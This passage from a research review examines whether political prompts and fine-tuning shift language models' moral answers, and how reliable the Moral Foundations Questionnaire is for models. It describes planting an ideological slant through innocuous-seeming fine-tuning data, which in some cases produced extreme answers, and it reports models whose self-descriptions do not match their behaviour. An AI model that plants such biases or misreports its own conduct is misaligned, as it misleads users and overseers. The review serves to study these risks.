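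The size of the shifts is harder to interpret. Each figure compares full endorsement with full rejection, but hardly anyone rejects care. Conservatives just give it a little less weight relative to the other foundations. These five results also have no human benchmark, because Yuan and colleagues compared the 100 people they recruited with the models only on utilitarianism (judging acts by their total benefit) and deontology (judging them by duties and rules). People who endorsed utilitarianism were 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who rejected it. The models moved in the same directions, by 2.35 and 1.95 points.

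Political prompts change moral answers, and moral prompts change political ones. A simple correlation would produce both effects, so they are not two independent confirmations of a deep connection. For example, a model might learn from 100 writers, 50 conservative and 50 liberal, where 35 of the conservatives and 15 of the liberals value authority highly. Learning that a writer is conservative raises the chance that they value authority from 50 to 70 per cent, and learning that they value authority raises the chance that they are conservative by the same amount. An association works in both directions whether morals shape politics, politics shapes morals, or something else, such as religion, shapes both.

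The two-way link shows that these models associate moral and political views strongly enough that a prompt supplying only one can change their answers about the other. A developer who instructs a model to be especially caring or fair could therefore move its political answers to the left, even though the instruction doesn't mention politics.

A model could produce this link just by knowing how different kinds of people talk, so the link does not show that the model's political answers follow from a moral outlook it holds. It also provides little evidence about unrequested spillover, because in all of these experiments the persona or moral profile was still in the prompt when the model answered, which would not be the case after fine-tuning.

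## Can questionnaire scores tell us anything about a model's morals?

A shift in a model's loyalty score matters only if the score is related to loyalty. Psychologists disagree about how well the MFQ measures moral concerns even in people, and some of its faults become more serious when the respondent is a politically trained model.

### The MFQ as a test for people

If loyalty is a single concern, people who rate one loyalty item highly should tend to rate the others highly too. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people answer similarly. They then calculate how well a proposed grouping reproduces the actual pattern of answers. On one common measure, the comparative fit index, 1 is a perfect match and 0.95 is the usual minimum for a good one.

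Zakharin and Bates (2021) collected the published results for the MFQ in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, and the five-foundation model fell short of that minimum in all of them. With the full 30 items, the index ranged from 0.68 among Swedish students to 0.88 in an Eastern European sample. Studies that used only the relevance ratings came closer, at 0.93 or 0.94.

Zakharin and Bates then developed a grouping that does fit, using answers from 2,039 people in Britain, and confirmed it in four other datasets that included American, Australian and Chinese respondents. The new grouping leaves care and fairness unchanged. It splits loyalty into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity into purity and sanctity. It narrows authority to respect for hierarchy and moves one of the authority items to loyalty to country. They also needed a factor for the general tendency to give high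 ratings, and another, which they call "moral tilt", for left-leaning or right-leaning patterns across all the foundations.

The split in loyalty matters for political training because a model trained on nationalist material could score higher on loyalty to country but no higher on loyalty to friends or family. The usual loyalty score would average the two.

Comparing groups is also a problem, because people with the same level of concern must get the same score whichever group they belong to, a property called measurement invariance. Zakharin and Bates review studies that found little support for the five foundations across 27 countries, and no basis for comparing the average scores of Black and White Americans. De Buck and Pauwels (2023) report in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* that the short Dutch version failed a weaker test of comparability between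 men and women in a sample of 1,496 students. A language model presumably differs from all these groups more than they differ from one another, which makes its scores even harder to compare with theirs.

Other studies in the same review found that people's MFQ scores change over time and tend to follow their political attitudes rather than cause them. If that is right, the MFQ partly measures politics, so a change in MFQ scores after political training is weaker evidence of a wider moral change.

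The MFQ-2 split fairness into two foundations, which answered some of these complaints and worked better across cultures. Other researchers are still checking the new version. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026), for example, sets out a plan to test a German translation on about 1,200 people. Even if the MFQ-2 is a better test for people, it may be a worse one for politically trained models, because the new equality items overlap even more with politics.

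### Political content in the items

The most damaging problem for this kind of research is that the MFQ includes political items. A model trained to praise a country's past will agree more strongly with the item "I am proud of my country's history," so its loyalty score will rise even if its judgments of a disloyal friend stay the same.

About ten of the 30 scored items touch on issues political parties argue about, though people will disagree about which items count.

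| Foundation | Item, in paraphrase | Political dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Killing a human being can never be right | Abortion, war, the death penalty |
| Fairness | Laws should above all ensure fair treatment | Discrimination law |
| Fairness | It is wrong that only rich children inherit a lot | Inheritance tax |
| Loyalty | Whether someone showed love for their country | Patriotism |
| Loyalty | Pride in one's country's history | How to teach national history |
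| Authority | Men and women have different roles in society | Feminism, family policy |
| Authority | A soldier should obey orders he disagrees with | Military service |
| Purity | Whether God would approve | Religion in public life |
| Purity | Some acts are wrong because they are unnatural | Gay rights |
| Purity | Chastity is a valuable virtue | Sex education |

A few such items can change a score a lot. Each foundation has six items, so if a model's rating of national pride rises by two points, its loyalty score rises by 2/6, or 0.33. That is about the expected difference in loyalty between two people whose politics differ by two standard deviations. If the model's rating of love of country also rises by two points, its loyalty score rises by 0.67 in total.

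These shifts would also match the direction moral foundations theory predicts. Left-wing training would increase agreement with the inheritance item, which would raise the fairness score. Right-wing training would increase agreement with the items on national pride and sex roles, which would raise the loyalty and authority scores. A model that had learned only to repeat political opinions would therefore appear to have acquired a liberal or conservative moral profile.

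Some items also involve more than one foundation. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the foundations relevant to each item. The model found the intended foundation every time and a second one in four of the 30 items, so it would be an exaggeration to say that many MFQ items have this fault. Overlap was much more common in a questionnaire on personal values, where 17 of 40 items had more than one label. For the MFQ item about laws, the model put the probability of fairness at 1.00 and of authority at 0.99, and *MoVa* suggests rewording the item to mention society instead of the government. But this check does not detect political content, so an item about national history can pass it if loyalty is the only foundation involved.

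The obvious remedy is to report scores with and without the political items. Without the ten in the table, five items remain for care, four each for fairness, loyalty and authority, and three for purity. Eight of the ten are agreement statements, so the relevance ratings have less political content. They also fit the five foundations better. The MFQ-2 has no relevance ratings, so studies that use it can't rely on them to reduce the political content.

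### Rephrased items, reversed answers and real dilemmas

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough test of the MFQ on language models so far. They gave 17 models the MFQ, a test of sexism and a test of racism. Fifteen were open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments. The other two were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each model answered each item separately, in five separate runs.

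To check reliability, the researchers rephrased the items without changing their meaning, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark. They measured the share of answers that stayed the same. The table shows the averages over the 17 models.

| Change | MFQ, average | MFQ, lowest and highest model | Sexism test, average | Racism test, average |
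|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items rephrased | 0.63 | 0.41, 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Answer order reversed | 0.58 | 0.40, 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Colon replaced by question mark | 0.88 | 0.61, 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Rephrasing changes people's answers too. Jung and colleagues recruited 150 Americans to answer both versions and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. On the MFQ, every model's consistency fell within the normal human range.

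Reversing the answer order is more worrying, because it has little or no effect on people's answers. On the MFQ it changed 42 per cent of the models' answers. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, since even the change of punctuation altered 12 per cent. The measure also counts a change from 4 to 3 the same as a change from 5 to 0, so a foundation score averaged over six items could be steadier than these figures suggest. Still, a study that uses only one answer order cannot measure how much the order affects its scores.

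Jung and colleagues also checked whether scores on different tests correlate as they do in people. Models with higher authority scores also scored higher on benevolent sexism, which treats women as pure and in need of protection (rank correlation 0.43). Models with higher fairness scores scored lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Both results match the human pattern, but both are correlations between questionnaires.

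The more important comparison was with the advice the models gave. The researchers collected 227 dilemmas, some from an existing dataset and others adapted from posts on Reddit advice forums. In one, an employee must decide whether to tell colleagues about an event from which the boss has deliberately excluded them. For each dilemma, the researchers decided which course of action favoured the relevant foundation, and GPT-4o judged whether a model's advice agreed with that course. Its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time. The comparison covered sixteen models and excluded Centaur, which did not follow the instructions well enough.

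For all five foundations, the correlation between a model's MFQ score and its advice was either weak or negative. A high authority score did not mean that a model would usually advise respecting authority. The correlations for sexism and racism were worse, ranging from weakly to strongly negative. Models that scored as less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to write more stereotyped reference letters and to recommend poorer neighbourhoods to Black users than to white ones.

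One weakness of the morality result is that the models gave similar advice, as the table shows, so there was little difference between them for an MFQ score to predict.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Share of advice favouring the foundation, lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 37 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Authority | 60 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
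| Purity | 44 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

On fairness, the highest and lowest models are only 0.12 apart, while the standard deviation between runs of the same model reaches 0.08. Some of the coding is also debatable. In one purity dilemma, a family friend refuses to shower regularly, and advice to confront her counts as favouring purity. A person who cares a lot about purity might well prefer to avoid her.

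The result also concerns differences between models, whereas spillover research is about changes within one model. MFQ scores could be useless for comparing Gemma with Llama and still rise when training makes one of them more deferential. Nobody has shown that the scores rise in this way, and a developer who relies on the MFQ is assuming that they do.

An earlier study by José Luiz Nunes and colleagues, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's MFQ scores with their answers to the moral foundations vignettes. Later papers describe its results differently. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, cite it for a gap between abstract principles and concrete judgements, while Jung and colleagues cite it for reasonable validity but low reliability. Such a gap would fit the newer models' loyalty results,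 which look ordinary on the MFQ but lenient on the vignettes. "Hypocrisy" may be too strong a word, since people's answers to the two instruments don't always agree either.

### Agreement and social desirability

A habit of agreeing may explain the high scores that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found. Questionnaire designers usually guard against this habit by wording some items the other way round, so that agreement lowers the score. Six of the 22 items in the sexism test that Jung and colleagues used are worded this way, but none of the MFQ's scored items are.

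Agreement bias distorts the gap between the individualizing and binding foundations less than it distorts the separate scores. If a model rates every item half a point too high, both averages rise by half a point and the gap stays the same. Near the top of the scale, however, the gap can narrow because scores cannot exceed 5. A true fairness score of 4.8 can rise by at most 0.2, while a lower loyalty score can still rise by the full half point.

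Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that questionnaire items make this easy because what they measure is so obvious. They gave eight open-weight models questionnaires on personality and personal values, not the MFQ. When they rewrote items to make their purpose less obvious, the models answered items about the same trait less consistently. Part of the consistency that looks like a stable character may therefore come from models recognizing what an item is about. MFQ items about cruelty and compassion are at least as easy to recognize.

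A shared habit of answering could affect many questionnaires at once. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and looked for patterns common to all of them. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. Models at one end were readier to endorse statements about having feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end were readier to endorse socially desirable statements. These two properties and four others that human raters scored together explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences in how strongly statements were related to the dimension.

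The MFQ-30 was one of the 45 questionnaires. Answers from the 34 models that completed it formed two factors rather than five. Moral foundations theory also groups its five foundations into two clusters, individualizing and binding, but the matching number alone does not show that the factors correspond to those clusters. One factor could instead reflect a general tendency to agree.

### Self-description and behaviour

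Song and colleagues also compared questionnaire scores with a measure closer to everyday use. They took 104 real queries, each with five prewritten replies that human raters had linked to particular values or personality traits, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. Two questionnaires on the same values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between questionnaire rankings and reply probabilities was only about 0.3. For personality, the corresponding correlations were 0.77 and 0.11 to 0.26.

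Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they gave the models demographic personas. The personas shifted questionnaire answers in the ways that real groups differ, but reply probabilities did not shift to match. If the same is true of political personas, questionnaire studies overstate how much those personas change a model. This is unlikely in every case, since political prompts have changed how much a model donated to charity and whom models blamed in family quarrels. Also, a model writing its own reply might not write any of the five that Song and colleagues scored.

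*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether the mismatch arises because the questionnaires were written for humans. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers grouped into five consistent traits. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same traits.

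The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable raters cannot explain this, because they agreed most about guardedness, where the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters put it almost two standard deviations above average. Only verbosity came close to a useful correlation, at 0.40. None of these traits is moral, but the study shows that a questionnaire can produce very consistent results and still predict almost nothing about behaviour.

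Contreras also found that models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the ratings of three model judges but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against model judges alone would have concluded that it worked. Jung and colleagues also used a model judge, but for the narrower task of deciding whether advice matched a given action.

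People's moral principles are also an imperfect guide to their conduct. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* examines this weak link in everyday life, using the MFQ in two of its studies. We therefore shouldn't expect a model's scores to predict its behavior perfectly. But a person's answers and actions are at least shaped by the same experiences, while developers may train a model to describe itself as careful without making it any more careful.

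### Moral foundations inside the model

Some evidence suggests that the scores are more than noise. Kirgis found that the correlations between foundations in models' vignette ratings partly match what the theory predicts. Yu and colleagues looked for the foundations in models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. They studied seven pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to predict text, and the version its developer had further trained to follow instructions.

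They started with about 200 short scenes for each foundation, some from the moral foundations vignettes and the rest written by a language model. They found the direction for loyalty by averaging the activations for the loyalty scenes and subtracting the average for other scenes. They then tested the directions on Reddit comments that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models and for all five foundations, labelled comments lay further along the matching direction than comparison comments did, though some of the differences were small. They report that a labelled comment would outrank a comparison comment more than 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is chance.

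Next, they added each direction to a model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2, a technique called steering. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the matching foundation score rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it, and the relationship was nearly linear. This is good evidence that MFQ-2 answers depend on something inside the model that also responds to moral content in ordinary text, and not just on a tendency to choose a particular digit.

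Steering provides weaker evidence that the scores measure separate moral concerns. It also changed the models' answers to a question about political ideology, so the internal directions for morality and politics overlap. Andersen and Dichas had trouble separating the foundations. When they steered Google's Gemma 4 towards loyalty, its loyalty score rose by 5.7 points on their 6–36 scale, but its authority score rose by 8.4 and its purity score by 5.9. However, they built their direction from a single pair of sentences, and one built from hundreds of scenes may be more precise.

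The steering experiments also used a questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to measure the result. They link internal activations to questionnaire answers, but do not show whether the same activations influence the advice a model gives about a dishonest colleague.

### When a constant bias cancels

Defenders of these questionnaires have a better argument for comparing a model with itself. Suppose a model always rates loyalty items 0.8 points too high. If its true score is 2.0 before political training and 2.4 afterwards, the questionnaire gives 2.8 and 3.2. Both numbers are wrong but the difference of 0.4 is right. More generally, suppose that

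measured score = a × true concern + b,

where b is a constant bias and a is how strongly the answers respond to the concern. If training leaves a and b alone, b cancels and the measured change is a times the true change. A researcher might then misjudge the size of a shift but not its direction.

The argument fails if training changes a or b, because the model's answering style has then changed along with, or instead of, its morals. With the true concern unchanged, the measured score still moves by

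(new a − old a) × true concern + (new b − old b).

For example, training might make a model's answers more cautious, so that every score moves halfway to 2.5, the middle of the scale. If this happened to the average profile of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested without a persona, care would fall from 4.11 to about 3.31 and fairness from 4.41 to 3.46. Loyalty and authority would barely move, and purity would rise from 1.95 to 2.23. The gap between the individualizing and binding foundations would halve from 1.92 to 0.96, close to the 0.89 of politically moderate Americans. A researcher could easily report a conservative shift when the model had only become more reluctant to give strong answers. This is a practical concern because flattened profiles do appear after fine-tuning.

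Yu and colleagues' results suggest that training can also change a. They measured how much the MFQ-2 score moved for a given amount of steering, averaged over the foundations. In Llama 3.1 8B, this figure was 0.41 for the base model and 1.42 for the instruction-trained version. In the Qwen models, it was two to four times smaller in the instruction-trained versions than in the base models. Instruction training is much more extensive than a typical political fine-tune, so a political fine-tune might change a less.

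Andersen and Dichas found that even a prompt can change how a model uses the answer scale. They used the MFQ's two unscored items as an attention check. A model passed if, on their six-point scale, it rated the maths item 3 or lower and the item about doing good 4 or higher. Three of their six models failed. These three had average scores close to those of real Norwegians, but only because they gave similar answers regardless of an item's content.

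Qwen3-8B passed the check 99 per cent of the time with the normal answer order but only about 30 per cent when the order was reversed. It seemed to be responding to the position of the numbers rather than to the labels. When the researchers told it to answer as a typical Norwegian adult, it passed about 98 per cent of the time with the reversed order. The persona had changed how the model used the scale as well as its moral scores, so comparing scores from before and after the persona was added would mix up the two effects. Political fine-tuning could cause the same problem.

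Answer order can also have a larger effect than the one under study. Andersen and Dichas measured each model's squared distance from the average Norwegian profile, adjusted for how much Norwegians vary. For Gemma 4, reversing the answer scale cut this distance from 5.42 to 2.80. Giving the model a Norwegian persona cut it from 3.65 to 2.05, averaged over both orders.

A matched control removes changes in answering style that come from fine-tuning in general, but not those that come from the political examples themselves. For instance, the political examples may be more emphatic than the control examples and teach the model to choose the ends of the scale. To detect this, a researcher can run the attention check and both answer orders before and after training. If the model passes the attention check both times, and its loyalty score rises in both orders on the items about family, teams and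 betrayal, the rise is probably not due to a new answering style or repeated political opinions.

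## How far does a fine-tuned political lean spread?

Fine-tuning can cause spillover even when the prompt contains no persona. Most researchers who have looked for this spillover measured how left-wing or right-wing a model's answers sound, not how much weight those answers give to care or loyalty.

### Training in a political lean

Political fine-tuning needs examples that all lean the same way. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) drew its examples from social media, using Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, for a right-wing model and Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for a left-wing one. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, discarded posts that didn't fit the intended lean or had little substance, and wrote an instruction that each remaining post could answer. It also wrote an answer with the opposite slant and, because many posts were badly argued, a clearer answer with the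 same slant. This produced 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples for supervised fine-tuning, and 2,800 and 2,300, respectively, for preference tuning.

Agiza and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single graphics processor. The models moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test and in GPT-4's ratings of their answers to five prompts. The prompts were about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology, so the results show that the training worked but don't show whether the political lean spread to other subjects.

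In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) object to sorting models into two groups. They trained models toward several positions between the progressive left and the conservative right, using more than one kind of task. The question in their title applies to all the studies below, because a fine-tuned model may have learned a set of views or only a way of talking.

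### Other political topics

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) provided the first clear evidence that a lean spreads. The researchers built a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, without openly partisan labels. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, leaving out questions that also touched on another. They then tested the models on all six topics.

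The researchers used GPT-4 to label each of a model's answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), then averaged the labels for each topic. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers on science are left-leaning, 30 per cent neutral and 10 per cent right-leaning. Its score is −0.5. If the shares after training are 20, 30 and 50 per cent, the score is +0.3 and the shift is +0.8, out of a possible 2.

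Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including topics not in their training data. GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Some rightward shifts were close to 2. A hundred examples were enough to move a model across topics, and the effect persisted when political examples made up only 2 per cent of the training data.

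Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, used the same dataset to measure the spread in four newer models. They trained each model on right-leaning answers about one topic and calculated the typical size of the change on the other five:

R = √[ (1/5) × sum over the five other topics of (score after − score before)² ].

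| Training topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

These are large changes on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B started at −0.78 on race, so a rightward shift of 0.68 would bring it close to neutral. (Squaring removes the sign, so R itself does not show the direction.)

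Two features of the test probably make the spread look larger than it would be in ordinary use. In the prompt they print, Zhang and colleagues tell the model to write from "a leaning perspective" without saying which side, and their judge could only choose left or right. The score therefore shows which side a model takes when pushed to take one. The topics also overlap. One crime question, for example, asks whether the justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people, which is equally about race. This overlap may be why the effects of training on crime spread furthest in three of the four models.

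Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, ran a stricter test by withholding a whole area of politics from the training data. They gave two copies of a model the same questions and candidate answers. One copy learned from the simulated preferences of an audience that was 90 per cent Democratic and 10 per cent Republican, and the other from those of an audience with the reverse split. The preferences came from real survey data. The withheld area was one of four (foreign policy; government, democracy and media; economic policy and welfare; culture, identity and immigration), and the researchers tested the copies only on that area, five times for each model.

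In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the two copies answered 34 or 40 per cent of the questions differently, depending on the prompt format. The Democratic-trained copy gave the more Democratic answers in every run. The partisan gap was at least about two-thirds as large as when training covered all four areas. In Mistral 7B, the gap was consistent mainly on economic policy and welfare. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the copies disagreed fairly often, but which one gave the more Democratic answers depended on the issue and the prompt format.

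Some of the disagreement between copies must be chance, but Törnberg and colleagues had no pairs trained on identical feedback to show how much. The 34 and 40 per cent averages also give a quarter of the weight to foreign policy, which had only eight questions. The consistent direction in Qwen is better evidence of spillover than the amount of disagreement.

Some transfer between topics may not involve ideology. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), training on survey answers about one topic brought a model's answers closer to people's on almost every other topic. The topics included online dating and parental controls on technology. The paper attributes this to overlap between topics, as when a question about religion is also about gender. The model may instead have learned how people's answers are usually distributed across the options, which would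 help on any survey. But neither effect would make a Democratic-trained copy and a Republican-trained copy move apart in a consistent direction, so the partisan results need a further explanation.

### From economics to moral questions

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Robert Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on matters beyond politics. The researchers prepared 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. The answers are dry, academic and factually defensible, and they pass content moderation. The researchers used keyword filters and manual review to check that the answers covered only economics, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

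Next, they asked each copy questions in ten categories outside economics, including health, history before 1900 and moral foundations. GPT-4.1 also served as the model judge. It scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers averaged the scores over repeated answers to the same prompt. The shift on a prompt p is

Δ(p) = average score after training − average score before training,

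and the shift for a category is the mean of Δ(p) over its prompts. If the starting model's answers to a question about promises average 0.55 and the trained model's average 0.40, the shift is −0.15, which is a move to the right.

The mean shift over the ten categories was +0.17 for the left-trained model and −0.19 for the right-trained one. The table shows the more detailed results from the paper's appendix, where the mean shifts are slightly larger, at +0.19 and −0.20.

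| Category | Right-trained | Left-trained | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education philosophy | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Interpersonal matters | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
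| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

On moral questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the shift runs from −0.22 to −0.09 for the right-trained model and from +0.12 to +0.21 for the left-trained one. Both shifts are clearly different from zero, but they are among the smallest in the table. The intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and a second model trained on the same data could well score differently.

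The judge scored how left-wing or right-wing each answer sounded but did not score care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, so these figures don't show whether the moral foundations themselves changed. A shift of −0.15 could mean that the model condemned disloyalty more, gave less weight to suffering, or gave the same verdicts in free-market terms. The first two would be different changes in its moral profile, and the third would hardly be a moral change at all.

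Robert Graham and colleagues also ran a version without a judge, in which the models chose between a right-coded and a left-coded option. On the 20 moral questions, the right-trained model chose the left-coded option 20 per cent of the time, the balanced model 53 per cent and the left-trained model 88 per cent. It is therefore unlikely that the judge's scoring produced the difference, or that only the vocabulary changed. But the options were still coded left and right, so this version is limited as a measure of morals in the same way.

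### Everyday topics and literal directions

The shift also appeared in eight everyday categories, such as planning a holiday and choosing food, though it was smaller there than on ideological topics. It barely affected the negative control, a set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills (for example, whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious). If training had made the models answer everything differently, the judge should have found a shift on these questions too.

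The researchers also asked about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork or stir clockwise or counterclockwise. The starting model chose the right-hand, clockwise, starboard or eastern option 47 per cent of the time. The right-trained models chose it 54 or 55 per cent of the time and the left-trained models 39 to 42 per cent. The choice between east and west did not change. These preferences are not political opinions, so at least part of the spillover is probably a loose association between words. This is a reason to interpret small shifts on everyday topics cautiously, because a scorer could mistake such an association for an outlook.

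### Training on music, business and office policy

Economics is close to politics, so Robert Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with less political subjects. Two of the datasets used 100 questions they wrote about musical taste. The right-coded answers came from an imagined conservative, working-class American who likes country music, and the left-coded ones from an imagined progressive who likes pop, indie and hip-hop. On moral questions, the right-coded model shifted by −0.16 and the left-coded one by +0.17, almost exactly as much as the economics models.

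After training on right-coded music answers, the model moved right by 0.18 on daily life and 0.13 on social norms, while the model trained on left-coded music answers moved left by 0.02 on each, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the music answers contain moral opinions. For example, the right-coded answer about what to play for children recommends songs with clean lyrics, which is close to a judgement about purity. The moral shift after music training may therefore not have come from musical taste alone.

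Another pair of music datasets contrasted a snobbish lover of classical music with someone open to every genre. After training on the snob's answers, GPT-4.1 moved right on interpersonal matters (−0.19) but left on non-Western politics (+0.10) and the environment (+0.08). The researchers say this is because a snobbish music professor does not fit neatly on either political side.

They also built datasets that a company might plausibly use. Training on 62 business and finance questions shifted the left-leaning version by +0.13 and the right-leaning version by −0.14, about three-quarters as much as academic economics did. Training on fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of an HR consultant who focuses on diversity and inclusion, produced a shift of +0.15. The workplace examples are less innocuous than the paper's title suggests, since they take positions on pronouns, why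 women leave companies and who suffers when everyone has to return to the office. Still, a company that wanted only a consistent HR assistant would probably not expect the assistant's answers about medicine or history to move left too.

### The balanced control and a weaker replication

The balanced economics model is the study's closest equivalent to a matched control. It moved slightly to the right in all ten categories, and by −0.03 on moral questions. The right-trained model's moral shift shrinks to −0.12 and the left-trained model's grows to +0.19 when they are measured from the balanced model instead of the starting model.

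Robert Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. A simpler explanation may be that the balanced answers taught the model to be neutral, which is a move to the right for a model that starts on the left. On economics questions kept out of training, the starting model scored 0.54 and the balanced model scored 0.50, the exact middle of the scale.

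The control matters more in the replication with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open-weight model from Google. The table compares the two models, and its last row gives the distance between the left-trained and right-trained versions.

| Training data | GPT-4.1, all ten categories | GPT-4.1, moral questions | Gemma 3, overall | Gemma 3, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +0.19 | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
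| Right-leaning | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Balanced | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Left minus right | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Gemma moved further right when trained on balanced answers than when trained on right-leaning ones, so on this measure there is no sign that the right-leaning slant itself moved it right. The left-leaning slant did have an effect.

The result was different in the version without a judge, where the right-trained Gemma chose left-coded options 18 percentage points less often than the starting model, and the balanced one only 6 or 7 points less often. Forced choices may be more sensitive, because a model that writes freely can keep its answer neutral, or they may exaggerate small preferences that would rarely show in conversation. Developers mostly care about conversation, so the open answers seem the better guide to practical effects. By that measure,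 Gemma's spillover was about a third of GPT-4.1's.

### Five examples in a prompt

Robert Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting. They put five of the training examples in the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics, not just economics. On new economics questions, prompting produced a shift nearly as large as fine-tuning did. The shift was −0.22 with right-leaning examples, compared with −0.23 for the fine-tuned model, and +0.22 with left-leaning examples, compared with +0.26.

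The results differed outside economics. With right-leaning examples, prompting had almost no effect on answers to moral questions, while fine-tuning shifted them by −0.17 in this comparison. With left-leaning examples, both methods shifted them by +0.15. Averaged over all ten categories, prompting produced more than three-quarters of the fine-tuning effect with left-leaning examples and about a twentieth with right-leaning examples.

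The researchers describe fine-tuning as amplifying what prompting reveals. That fits the left-leaning results in several categories, but not the results on moral questions, where the left-leaning prompt already had the full effect and the right-leaning prompt had none. GPT-4.1's earlier training may keep it from giving right-leaning answers until further training changes the weights. If so, a developer who tests five right-leaning examples in a prompt and sees no moral shift could still get one after fine-tuning.

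### Extreme answers

Average shifts can hide rare but serious changes, so the researchers asked the model eight open questions, 20 times each, about its views on subjects such as immigrants, Jewish people and gay marriage. The wording did not invite extreme answers. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was extreme.

| Model | Share of answers judged extreme |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% |
| Economics, balanced | 0% |
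| Economics, left-leaning | 1% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 28% |
| The same right-leaning content in a chatbot's usual tone | 2% |
| Business and finance, right-leaning | 8% |
| Music, left-coded | 6% |
| Music, right-coded | 51% |
| Workplace policy | 0% |

The 28 per cent figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 7 to 48 per cent, because the rate varied from 0 to 70 per cent across the eight questions. Even so, the contrast with the balanced model is hard to dismiss. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the tone changed from academic to chatbot. The academic style may have encouraged the model to treat prejudice as a scholarly position, or the chatbot tone may have kept it closer to the behaviour its developer had trained.

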